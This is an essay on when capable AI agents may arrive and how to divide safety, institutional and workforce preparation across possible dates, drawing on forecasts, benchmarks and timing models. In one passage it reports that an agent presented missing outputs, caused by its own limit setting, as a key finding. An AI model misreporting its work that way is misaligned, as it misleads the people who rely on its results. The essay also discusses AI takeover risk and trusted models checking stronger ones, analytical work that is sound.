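# Preparing for capable AI agents if they take another decade to arrive: safety research, institutions and work

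## The prediction of a slow decade and where it stands

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and acting with little supervision, whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops. An agent asked to fix a fault in a company's billing software reads the code, makes a change, runs the tests, looks at what broke and tries again, sometimes for hours before a person sees anything. Programmers already hand agents a good deal of their work, but a capable agent is one that an employer would choose over a skilled person for most long tasks done on a computer.

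Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. It is a research problem because developers train a model by rewarding behaviour that looks right, rather than writing its goals directly, and a model can do well in training without learning what they meant. With a chatbot, the result is a bad answer that somebody may notice, but an agent with access to email, money and code will already have acted by the time anyone notices. The largest worry is about transformative AI, which means AI powerful enough to take over the world if misaligned, or to double the pace of scientific and technological progress.

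How much anyone can prepare for capable agents depends on when they arrive. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level, and it works best as a probability distribution over many years, because a single date doesn't show how unsure the forecaster is. Training a cohort of researchers can easily take five years, and so can staffing a competent regulator or negotiating a treaty that countries can verify. Almost none of that will be ready if capable agents arrive in 2027, but a lot of it could be by 2035, provided people start. Forecasts of a slow decade are therefore worth considering even for people who doubt them, and the best known is Andrej Karpathy's.

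### Why Karpathy expected a decade

Karpathy was an early member of OpenAI and led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. In October 2025 he objected to industry talk of a "year of agents" and said that "decade of agents" was more accurate. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him what would take so long. Karpathy compared an agent to an employee or intern, and said nobody was yet giving agents an employee's tasks because the agents didn't work. He said they lacked intelligence, handled images and other non-text material poorly, and could not operate a computer the way an office worker does. They also had no continual learning, so a user could not tell an agent something once and count on it to remember.

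Karpathy admitted that he chose ten years, rather than one or fifty, by intuition. He had spent about fifteen years watching predictions in the field turn out well or badly, the remaining problems looked hard but solvable, and when he averaged it out, it felt like a decade. The estimate also reflects his own experience of starting too soon. At OpenAI he had worked on Universe, a project that tried to train agents to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. He thinks it failed because it came years too early. An agent pressing keys at random almost never earns a reward to learn from, and the language models that would have given it a starting point did not exist. He thinks researchers have repeatedly tried to build complete agents before they had the necessary parts, and in 2025 he suspected that some parts were still missing.

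Karpathy based the rest of his argument on self-driving cars. Carnegie Mellon University had a truck driving itself on roads in 1986. Around 2014, a Waymo car drove Karpathy around Palo Alto without a fault, and he thought the product was close. More than a decade later, he still considered the work unfinished because the fleets were small and uneconomical, and remote staff stood by to help the cars.

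The reason, as he put it, is a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has its first nine of reliability, 99% is the second, 99.9% the third, and each further nine costs about as much work as the one before. Put as a formula, if one nine costs an amount of work *W*, then getting the failure rate down to *f* costs *W* × log₁₀(1/*f*). The first impressive demonstration therefore comes after a small fraction of the total effort. For agents the later nines matter a great deal, because long tasks multiply errors. Suppose a task has 100 steps and any single mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes the task about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step it finishes about 90% of the time, and at 99.99% about 99%. (Real agents can catch and repair some of their own mistakes, so this is a pessimistic model.)

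Karpathy roughly recalls that Tesla gained two or three nines of reliability during his five years there, or about two years for each. At that pace, a decade starts to look like a natural estimate. Under the rule, each nine takes the same amount of work, but that work could be finished sooner if more engineers join in or if AI systems take over some of the engineering. Much of the disagreement about timelines in late 2026 is over this possibility.

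The comparison with self-driving does not fit every kind of work. A driving error can kill someone, so carmakers need very high reliability before they can sell anything, whereas a clumsy draft email does little harm. Karpathy allowed for this, but he said serious software needs similar reliability to driving, since one mistake can leak the personal data of millions. Patel also objected that self-driving teams had spent years on basic perception and common sense, which language models now provide with little extra work. Karpathy was only half persuaded, and doubted that models generalise as well as that implies. He did concede that software spreads far more easily than anything physical, since copying a model costs much less than building a car. On balance, the objections seem to weaken the analogy but not refute it. They suggest that agents will be useful well before they are reliable, which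 is roughly what happened next.

The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* reports that Karpathy wrote about 80% of his code by hand in November 2025 and left the other 20% to agents. In December the proportions flipped. He said that agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" that month, and called it the biggest change to how he works in about two decades of programming. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* reports that, some weeks later, he described asking an agent in plain English for a video analysis dashboard. He said the agent worked for thirty minutes, solved the problems it ran into and delivered what would have been a weekend project three months earlier.

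He took back his verdict that agents don't work, but he still complained that the models make wrong assumptions and build on them without checking, don't ask when something is unclear, don't push back when they should, and write a thousand lines where a hundred would do. He also still thought agents needed a person for direction, judgement and taste. These complaints fairly describe an agent that falls short of "capable" in the sense above, but they don't show how many years it will take to close the gap. He had expected to wait years for an agent he could hand most of his coding to, but he had one after about two months.

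### Three things "slow" can mean

People who expect a slow decade often agree on the phrase and mean different things by it.

Karpathy mostly meant that capabilities improve slowly, so nobody, in a laboratory or outside it, would have a capable agent until the 2030s. This version is the most favorable for preparation because everyone gets the extra time, including alignment researchers and governments. But the researchers would spend those years studying systems weaker than the ones they worry about.

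A second possibility is that capable systems exist fairly soon but the economy adopts them slowly. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the fullest case for this in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between inventing better models, building useful products on top of them, and spreading those products through firms and public bodies. Each stage has its own speed, and the last depends on how fast people and organisations change their habits. Their main precedent is electricity. Factory owners gained little from swapping a steam engine for an electric motor. The large gains came when they rebuilt the factory floor around many small motors and retrained the workers, which took about forty years from Edison's first power station. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the slowest uptake where errors are dangerous, as in medicine. They also warn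 against reading too much into counts of users. In an August 2024 survey that they cite, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

One reply is that an agent needs no new factory, because it uses the same screen, files and programs as the person it works beside. Trying one is also getting cheaper. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarised research by Epoch AI which found that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology did, and that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that frequent use doesn't mean firms have reorganised, and the economic evidence so far supports them. Epoch's own researchers think AI's economic impact is growing more slowly than its test scores. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weakest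 for the AI companies, which have strong reasons to adopt their own agents at once and need nobody's permission to do it.

Because of that exception, slow adoption gives some groups more time than others. Workers, schools, insurers and sector regulators get years to adjust. Alignment researchers get very little time, because a dangerous model is dangerous in the laboratory that trained it, even if few hospitals have bought it. People working to prevent misuse get less time than one would hope, because criminals can start using a model without going through a formal purchasing process.

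Finally, governments could delay development on purpose, alone or by agreement. The delay would last as long as the political will behind it, and governments could choose how to use it. For instance, they could pause development at a threshold until alignment research reaches an agreed standard, which would not happen in a natural slowdown. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project want such a delay and have written a plan for one, *AI 2040*. A deliberate delay can also end abruptly, leaving those who relied on it with less time than they had planned for.

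### The evidence for an early arrival

The Remote Labor Index is the clearest single measure of how far agents have come since Karpathy's forecast. Human judges compare an agent's work on real freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis, with what a paid professional delivered. The score is the share of projects where the agent's work is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025, and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, about double the next best model's score. In November 2026, Anthropic's announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* gave a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

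Part of the rise comes from better equipment around the models. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes the set-up behind the 15.8%: a virtual computer with more than thirty professional programs, up to 24 hours of computing per project, and a second agent that reviews the work as a demanding client would and sends it back for revision. This hardly weakens the result, since an employer would not care whether the model or the equipment produced it. The gap between models does matter. Anthropic's table put both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 21%, half the leader's score. Even 41.3% is short of "most", and these projects start with a written brief and end with a file to deliver.

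Karpathy listed computer use among the abilities that agents lacked, and that item is now especially out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task. The company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes per task.

The most aggressive forecast came on 10 November 2026 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately and substantially slows development. They mean the point at which an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that before 2028 AI will be better than top human experts at virtually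 every task and able to automate all white-collar work. Before this update, even Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only even odds of the superhuman researcher arriving before 2029.

Their main reason was a study of one company, Anthropic, by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. METR had special access to the company and estimated that it was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times that rate would be unsurprising. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which Lifland and colleagues convert into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Making each employee 1.7 times as productive would speed up progress by less than this, because research also depends on computing power and experiments. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance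 of such a speed-up by November at under 4%.

They then ran the new figure through several methods:

- Extending the recent trend in "research taste", a model's skill at choosing which experiments to run, gives July or September 2027.
- Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated gives late 2027.
- Extending what staff report about their own productivity gains gives mid-2028, though staff may flatter the tools.
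- Their full model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026, gives a median of February 2027. The date moves later if the runs must also match a more modest 1.2-fold speed-up in May.

Several of the methods that agree rely on the same company's recent past, so they are not independent of one another. The central figure is also hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help rival developers, and that much of this evidence could be interpreted in more than one way. If the true figure is near 1.3, most of the surprise that moved the forecasters presumably disappears. The forecasters also published in a hurry, by their own account, and Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading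 AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put measured progress at about 65% of the pace in the forecasters' earlier scenario, later revised to about 75%. Still, not all of METR's evidence depends on one company's private information. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested public models and found that the skills needed for AI research were improving fast and that the improvement was getting harder to measure.

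### The evidence for a later one

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round in October, which covered six models and eleven tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Graders marked each result against the requirements a human employee would have to meet, with 100% meaning that Epoch could safely hand the task over. The two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, argue that 65% is still a failure, because a manager would have rejected or sent back all of that work, and somebody has to find the faults before fixing them.

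Their examples are more informative than the score. In one, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment and set the limit on the tested models' output so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. An employer would worry more about an employee who did that than about one who was slow. In general, the models did well on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and badly on tasks that required judgement or picking up a house style from examples. The Remote Labor Index mostly tests work with a clear brief, which may be why its figures have changed so fast.

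*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in the November round, none of six models met the employee standard on any task, as in the previous round. The models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work. Two details weaken this result as evidence for a slow decade. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task from the test in October because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, so the lack of passes is partly due to that removal. Fable 5.2 also averaged 82% in November. If the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose by 17 points in under a month.

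In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord makes a different case, based on disagreement among experts rather than on an obstacle others missed. His median for transformative AI is 2038, his 80% interval runs from 3 years to 100 years, and he gives about a one in five chance that it will arrive within five years. He argues that very well-informed people, from different fields and with different evidence, differ by decades, so anyone with a narrow forecast has to believe that nearly all the others are wrong. Most of the experts are also unsure themselves. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's median for AI matching top experts was 2030, but he gave a 10% chance that it would arrive within a year and another 10% that it would take more than 25 years.

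Ord's date and the others are not forecasts of the same thing, which makes the spread between them look wider than it is.

| Forecaster | What they forecast | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Karpathy, October 2025 | An agent one would hire like an employee or intern | About a decade |
| Ege Erdil of Epoch AI, as cited by Ord | Full automation of remote work | 2045 |
| Ord, 2026 | Transformative AI | 2038 |
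| Kokotajlo, as cited by Ord | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers | 2027 |

Capable agents are easier to build than transformative AI and should come first. Ord's 2038 is therefore compatible with capable agents around 2030, and it supports Karpathy's original decade less than the dates alone suggest. Ord also wrote before METR's report, which should move the middle of the distribution earlier. His reason for keeping the distribution broad still holds, because one partly redacted study of one company is not enough to rule out the 2030s.

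### What could still slow things down

Chips are one possible cause of slower AI progress. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, from October 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Even the slower rate is far above growth in most industries.

Money could also run short. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% in a day, and Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would delay data centres. An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Ord had already listed a burst bubble among the things that could displace today's leading companies by 2035. Two days before the drop, American voters had voted against data centres in nearly all of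 the 41 local measures CNBC counted across ten states. Local bans mostly push construction elsewhere, but they add delay and cost just as money becomes harder to raise.

Regulation has done little to slow development so far. State laws in California and New York require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. President Trump told foreign leaders in November that his government opposes "any form of robust regulation". OpenAI has said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Slower releases would delay adoption but would not make the models inside the company less capable.

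All of these except regulation work by limiting computing power or the money to buy it, and progress may depend less on computing power than it appears to. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have dominated the recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outside estimates have usually been too high. If so, a shortage of chips would slow progress less than forecasters who track training runs would expect. It would still have some effect, because researchers need computing power to find better algorithms, and Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A long shortage of chips or money would probably slow progress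 after a lag, but a bad year on the stock market might have no visible effect.

A slow decade is less likely now than when Karpathy predicted it. The likelihood of slow progress in capabilities has fallen most. A decade without capable agents would now require a lasting shortage of computing power, or final gains in reliability that come slowly and that AI labour does not speed up. The likelihood of slow adoption has fallen much less, at least outside the AI companies. Deliberate delay differs from both, because the people now calling for it most urgently are forecasters who expect superhuman AI researchers in 2027.

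## When extra years add safety, and how to divide effort

A later arrival date improves safety only if people use the extra years for work that takes years. A government that starts training AI inspectors in 2027 could have experienced ones by 2035, but if it waited until 2034, no amount of money would give them the same experience in time. A manual for shutting down one company's 2027 model would probably be useless by 2035. A lot of other work would be just as useful in 2035 if people started it in 2033.

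Lead time is the number of years between starting a preparation and needing it. If capable agents take another decade to arrive, almost any project could have a long lead time, so it is useful to know which projects need one.

### Four tests for a preparation

Four questions pick those projects out:

1. How long is its serial time, the shortest time the project can take when its steps must follow one another, however many people work on it? Extra staff cannot get a parliament to ratify a treaty that diplomats have not yet agreed.
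2. Can later money or AI labour shorten that time? A program that takes ten engineers three years today might take agents a month in 2033. A study of how workers fare five years after retraining will still take five years.
3. How bad is its staleness, the loss of value of early work when technology, companies or politics change before anyone uses it?
4. What is its early value, meaning what the project has already delivered if capable agents arrive before it finishes?

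An extra decade helps most with projects whose steps must be done in sequence over many years and can't be sped up later, whose results stay relevant, and which are of some use early on. Few projects have all three qualities, and some of them tend to conflict. Work tailored to today's models is often useful immediately but quickly becomes outdated, while general theory usually takes longer to become useful and stays relevant for longer.

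### What a project is worth when nobody knows the date

Planners can put an uncertain arrival date into a sum:

EV = Σ p(t) · v(t)

EV is the project's expected value, p(t) is the chance that capable agents arrive in year t, and v(t) is what the project has delivered by then. The four tests are all about v(t). Serial time sets the earliest year in which v(t) can reach its maximum, early value is the value of v(t) before then, and staleness lowers v(t) in later years. The question about later money and AI labour is whether a project that starts in 2032 could catch up with one that started in 2027.

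Suppose diplomats need ten years to complete a treaty that provides no safety until it takes effect and 100 units once it does. A team that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour provides 6 units a year for ten years, or 60 in all. The units and the two forecasts below are invented.

| Capable agents arrive | Early forecast | Late forecast | Treaty has delivered | Testing team has delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
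| After 2 years | 40% | 10% | 0 | 12 |
| After 5 years | 30% | 15% | 0 | 30 |
| After 8 years | 15% | 15% | 0 | 48 |
| After 10 years or more | 15% | 60% | 100 | 60 |

Under the early forecast, the treaty is worth 0.15 × 100 = 15 units and the testing team is worth 0.40 × 12 + 0.30 × 30 + 0.15 × 48 + 0.15 × 60 = 30. Under the late forecast, the treaty is worth 60 and the team 48.9, so the treaty becomes the better choice. If the two forecasts get equal weight, the treaty is worth 37.5 and the team about 39.5, which is close enough to justify funding both.

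The sum is also useful for designing projects. If the diplomats arrange their work so that even an unfinished treaty is worth 20 units from year five on, the treaty project's value rises from 15 to 24 under the early forecast and from 60 to 66 under the late one, even if the negotiation takes just as long. Those 20 units could come from trained inspectors and a working hotline between governments, for example.

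Ord does a simpler version of this in *Broad Timelines*, his Forethought essay. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect, counting the planning, the publishing deal, the writing, the wait for the publisher and at least a year for readers to act on it. He puts the chance of transformative AI within that time at one in five, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would have with no deadline. Ord used to think there was no time left to write another book, and now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

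The 80% figure depends heavily on the forecast. In the same essay, Ord splits Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast for AI as good as top experts by American presidential term, giving a 28% chance of arrival during the current term and 35% during the next. On those figures, a project that finishes in January 2033 would keep only 37% of its value, and Kokotajlo has since moved his dates earlier. A project that must finish before capable agents arrive would lose even more, because they should come sooner than AI as good as top experts.

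A person's best option can remain the best even after a large discount for the risk of finishing too late because, as Ord points out, it is often several times better than their second best. An option three times as good as the alternative is still better with a 37% chance of finishing in time, since 3 × 0.37 is a little over 1. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it stays the best about half the time after they allow for AI timelines. He adds that safety work is more neglected now than it will be later, which raises the value of direct work today and can matter more than the risk of finishing too late.

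### Growth, and how much of it comes late

A research field's growth can compound, because the people it trains can train others. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) puts the historical growth of the effective altruism community, which has funded much of the early work on AI safety, at 10–25% a year. At those rates, a field would be 2.6 to 9.3 times its original size after ten years, but only about 1.2 to 1.6 times after two. If capable agents arrived in two years, the field would miss nearly all of the growth possible in ten.

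A growing field also does most of its work late. A field that stays the same size does ten units of work in ten years, while one that grows by 25% a year does about 33, with roughly 55% of it in the last three years. If agents arrive three years before a ten-year plan ends, the growing field loses more than half of its planned work.

Ord gives two examples of what growth can do. In 2009 he and the philosopher Will MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have joined. About ten years ago Allan Dafoe told him about a new field called AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. But Ord picked both successes in hindsight, and movements that stall early rarely get written about. Forethought admits that a movement can fizzle out, lose its money or drift from its values, and proposes subtracting this risk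 from the growth rate. With a 5% risk of collapse each year, a field that otherwise grows 25% a year has an expected size after ten years of 5.6 times its starting size, rather than 9.3 times, and a 40% chance of no longer existing.

### Mosca's inequality and the move to new encryption

Governments and technology companies are already preparing for another machine whose arrival date nobody knows. Public-key encryption allows two computers to set up a secret channel without having shared a password first, and banks, hospitals and armies depend on it. A large enough quantum computer could break the common kinds, RSA and elliptic-curve encryption. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that organisations must replace them before anyone builds such a machine, and sooner still where data has to stay secret for a long time. His rule, known as Mosca's inequality,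 is to start now if

x + y > z

where x is how many years the data must stay secret, y is how many years the replacement will take, and z is how many years remain until the machine exists. The secrecy time counts because a spy can copy encrypted files today and decrypt them later. Suppose a hospital must protect its records for 15 years and needs 10 years to replace its systems. It should start now unless it is confident that the machine is at least 25 years away.

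Replacing cryptography takes a long time because many of the steps depend on earlier ones. The US standards agency, NIST, published three quantum-resistant standards in August 2024. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024) reports that getting from a standard to full use has historically taken 10 to 20 years. At that pace, the new standards would be in full use between 2034 and 2044. Engineers have to revise the rules computers use to communicate, rewrite shared software libraries and redesign security chips. The bodies that issue digital certificates must also update their systems before the applications that rely on them can switch, and then customers have to buy and install the new products.

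The official deadlines are earlier than that. President Trump's executive order of 22 June, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, 2026), requires the federal government's most sensitive systems to use the new methods to set up secret keys by 31 December 2030 and to sign documents by 31 December 2031. The earlier government-wide target was 2035 (The Hacker News, 2026). Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2026) issued the final version of NIST's transition report in October. *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that NIST will deprecate RSA and elliptic-curve encryption at every approved key size after 2030. NIST says the deadlines "leave little margin" (quoted in Coker, *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*, 2026). Canada, Australia, Japan and the UK have set milestones between 2028 and 2030 for critical government systems, and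 Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare aim to finish their own transitions in 2029.

Meeting the American deadline would still be too late for some secrets. If an agency sends a file under the old encryption in late 2030 and has to keep it secret for ten years, the file is safe only if no adversary has the machine before late 2040. Signatures are easier because nobody can forge one until the machine exists, which may be part of why they get an extra year.

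In *A Cryptography Engineer’s Perspective on Quantum Computing Timelines* (2026), Filippo Valsorda, who maintains cryptography software for the Go programming language, moved his finishing date for a plan like this from 2035 to 2029. He did so after two new papers lowered estimates of how powerful a quantum computer must be to break elliptic curves. He says he doesn't fully understand the physics but argues that he doesn't need to. In his view, an engineer could justify waiting only by being almost certain that no such machine will exist in 2030, and no outsider can be that certain when experts are worried.

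He had been drafting an article advising people to use the remaining time to adapt their systems to the new signatures, which are much larger than the old ones. He dropped that advice and now says to ship what exists, even though it is awkward. He also expects that some security hardware may not be ready in time, because chips take so long to replace. A file-encryption tool he works on waited while a standards group spent almost two years choosing a stable label for a new scheme, without changing the scheme's design, and more programmers would not have shortened that wait.

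This migration is close to ideal by the four tests. It has a long serial time, and money or AI agents could speed up the coding but not much of the purchasing, hardware replacement or committee work. The standards are already published, so the work is unlikely to go stale, and it has value early because each system is protected as soon as it switches. Few preparations for AI will do as well. Alignment researchers have nothing like the 2024 standards to work from, so they can't estimate y with much confidence or be sure they are building the right thing. They can still treat z as Valsorda does, by planning for the early end of the credible range wherever being late would be disastrous.

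### Ord's case for leaving research until later

The main argument against starting everything now is that early work may turn out to be misdirected or unnecessary. Ord made this argument in July 2014 in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, which is about threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. He compared planners to nearsighted people, who can't see distant threats clearly. A researcher could spend a decade making self-improving AI safer and then learn that she had worked on the wrong part of the problem, that mainstream researchers would have solved it anyway, or that regulation mattered more. The same effort would have achieved more later, when she could see what was needed.

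But he also gave several reasons to act early. Changing a movement's direction helps more the sooner it happens, and so does acquiring a lasting skill. Growth leaves more people to do the later work. Finally, some work has to be done in sequence, as a builder must put up the ninth floor before the tenth. He called this serial depth, which means the same as serial time. He thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value it would have later, and that an hour spent on growth or on finding a better direction had ten times the value. If both guesses were right, an hour spent on growth or direction was worth a hundred hours of specific research. He concluded that the next decade should go mainly to direction, skills and growth, and that most research on particular risks should come afterwards.

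Ord's advice depended on a long horizon. He relied on a survey of 174 experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the leading AI researchers in the group. He therefore expected most of the risk from AI to be 25 to 35 years away. He also thought an hour spent recruiting early on could easily yield a hundred hours of work later. At 25% annual growth, a hundredfold increase takes about 21 years, which is within his horizon but about twice as long as a decade.

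He was right to worry that research would go stale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared three years after he wrote, and safety research tailored to the leading systems of 2014 would have needed a lot of rework. But the decade he set aside for growth ended in 2024, and his median of 2038 now leaves about twelve years. By his reasoning, a much larger share of the effort should go into direct research now than in 2014. He always allowed for some early research, to find out whether a risk was real, to earn academic respect and to keep a movement from becoming too abstract to attract anyone.

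Serial depth was the consideration he was least sure about. The business examples he knew of covered a couple of years at most, and he couldn't say how far ahead research had to begin. The encryption migration covers a much longer period, but most of the delay comes from coordinating organisations rather than from research. That suggests serial time gives institutions a stronger reason to start early than it gives researchers.

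Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argued for the opposite default of favouring earlier work, and work on risks that might come early, when other things are equal. He reasoned that nobody knows when the risks will arrive, extra work on a problem has diminishing returns, and more people will join later. If a field's output rises with the square root of the number of researchers, one more person in a field of 100 adds three times as much as one more in a field of 900. A field that grows by 25% a year goes from 100 to over 900 in a decade, so the growth that makes a late arrival safer also reduces how much each person's work adds if agents do arrive late.

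Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* leans the same way. In its quantitative model of when funders should spend, strategies that do well across many possible worlds involve spending at a higher rate now. But the model handles research by outsiders poorly, which matters most on long timelines, so it is least reliable for a slow decade. Funders could follow both this result and Ord's by spending faster and putting much of the money into training people.

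### Forethought's comparison of 2027, 2035 and 2045

The reasoning so far treats preventing a catastrophe as equally valuable whenever it happens. Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill drop that assumption in the January 2026 Forethought research note that supplied the growth figures above. They compare how much good a given effort could do, which they call leverage, if AI fully automates AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They leave aside how likely each date is.

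Let P be the chance that humanity avoids a takeover by AI, and V the value of the future if it does. The expected value of the future is then P × V, which one can draw as a rectangle with sides P and V. People can enlarge it in two ways:

- Takeover impact comes from reducing the risk of takeover. It equals the increase in P multiplied by V.
- Trajectory impact comes from improving the future that follows, for example by preventing a coup that uses AI. It equals P multiplied by the increase in V.

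Cutting takeover risk by one percentage point is therefore worth more at a date when the future without a takeover would be better. To compare the dates, each author estimated V as the product of four probabilities, each conditional on the earlier ones being met. These are the probabilities that the world avoids a state in which fewer than 20 people control nearly everything, that it avoids other catastrophes such as war or an engineered pandemic, that enough people with good values have power, and that those people neither lock in mistakes nor fail to bargain with others.

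| | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | Taylor, 2045 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 | MacAskill, 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Good enough values in power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| No failure of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
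| Value of the future | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

(Taylor's percentages for 2045 multiply to nearly 0.16, rather than the 0.14 that Forethought gives. The order of the dates does not change.)

The top row combines Taylor's estimates for the United States and China. For 2027, she gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining a decisive advantage over every other country, with a 22% chance of a coup if it does. She gives China a 10% chance of such an advantage, with a roughly 50% chance of extreme concentration of power if it does. The total risk is 0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.50, or about 24%, which leaves a 76% chance of avoiding both outcomes. For 2035, she lowers the American figures to 55% and 10% because AI would probably improve more slowly after it automates research, giving institutions more time to react. But she raises China's chance of a decisive advantage to 30%,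 which offsets most of the reduction in American risk, so the total falls only to about 20%.

Taylor and MacAskill both find that the future is worth most if automation comes in 2035. Compared with 2027, it is worth 1.29 times as much on Taylor's figures and 1.54 times on MacAskill's. People working to prevent AI takeover should therefore focus on 2027 only if they could cut the risk then by at least 1.29 times (Taylor) or 1.54 times (MacAskill) as much as in 2035. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start today probably meet this condition. Funders probably don't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in two years, and a slower transition might let them hire many AI researchers.

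For trajectory impact they favour later dates, tentatively around 2045. They expect P to be higher by then, since more people will have worked on the problem and a slower transition would give weaker, trusted models more chance to check stronger ones. One argument for earlier dates is that today's models learn from human writing and so understand human values fairly well, while whatever replaces them by 2045 might not. They can't tell whether V would be easier or harder to raise later, and the numbers in the table do not cover this half of the argument.

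The authors' agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Their estimates of the future's value differ by a factor of four or five for both 2027 and 2035, mostly because Taylor thinks whoever holds power is far more likely to have good enough values. Their ratios between dates are more alike, but rest largely on the rows for values and reflection. Taylor's estimates in those two rows alone would make the future about 25% more valuable in the 2035 column than in the 2027 column, whereas her top row alone would add only about 5%. The authors call several of these estimates "illegible guesses", and one of them was especially unsure about the reflection row. China's role also matters a lot. If Taylor had given China the same coup risk as America, her top-row figure for 2045 would be about 94% rather than 75%, though 2035 would still have the highest total.

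Taylor and MacAskill say much of this themselves. They call the piece a rough note and write that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put 2027 first. Before doing the calculations, they had expected longer timelines to look better and had not appreciated how much a greater chance of Chinese leadership would count against longer timelines. They want readers to keep the idea of multiplying the risk reduction by the value of what it saves.

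How to divide effort depends on how likely each date is as well as on leverage. A person who considers 2027 twice as likely as 2035 should give 2027 more weight, even on MacAskill's ratio of 1.54 in favor of 2035. The forecasts of November 2026 moved many people toward earlier dates. The ratios are too small and uncertain to outweigh a strong view about dates, but they are a reason not to treat early arrival as the only case worth working on.

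### Whether work for a late arrival can wait

The practical disagreement is about which work to do first. People who favour short timelines argue that work for an early arrival must happen now, whereas work for a late arrival can begin once it is clear that agents are late. They think they would lose only some time if they prepared for 2028 and nothing happened, but would lose everything if they prepared for 2040 and agents arrived in 2028. They also think work for an early arrival is more useful in the late case than the reverse. Better monitoring of today's models will probably be of some use in 2035, but a school outreach programme does very little for 2028.

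A simple example makes the case even stronger. A hundred researchers think agents are equally likely to arrive in five years or in ten, and want to devote the same total work to each scenario. All hundred should spend the first five years on the early scenario, because if agents have not arrived by then, all hundred will spend the next five on the late one. Splitting into two groups of fifty at the start would give the late scenario more work in total.

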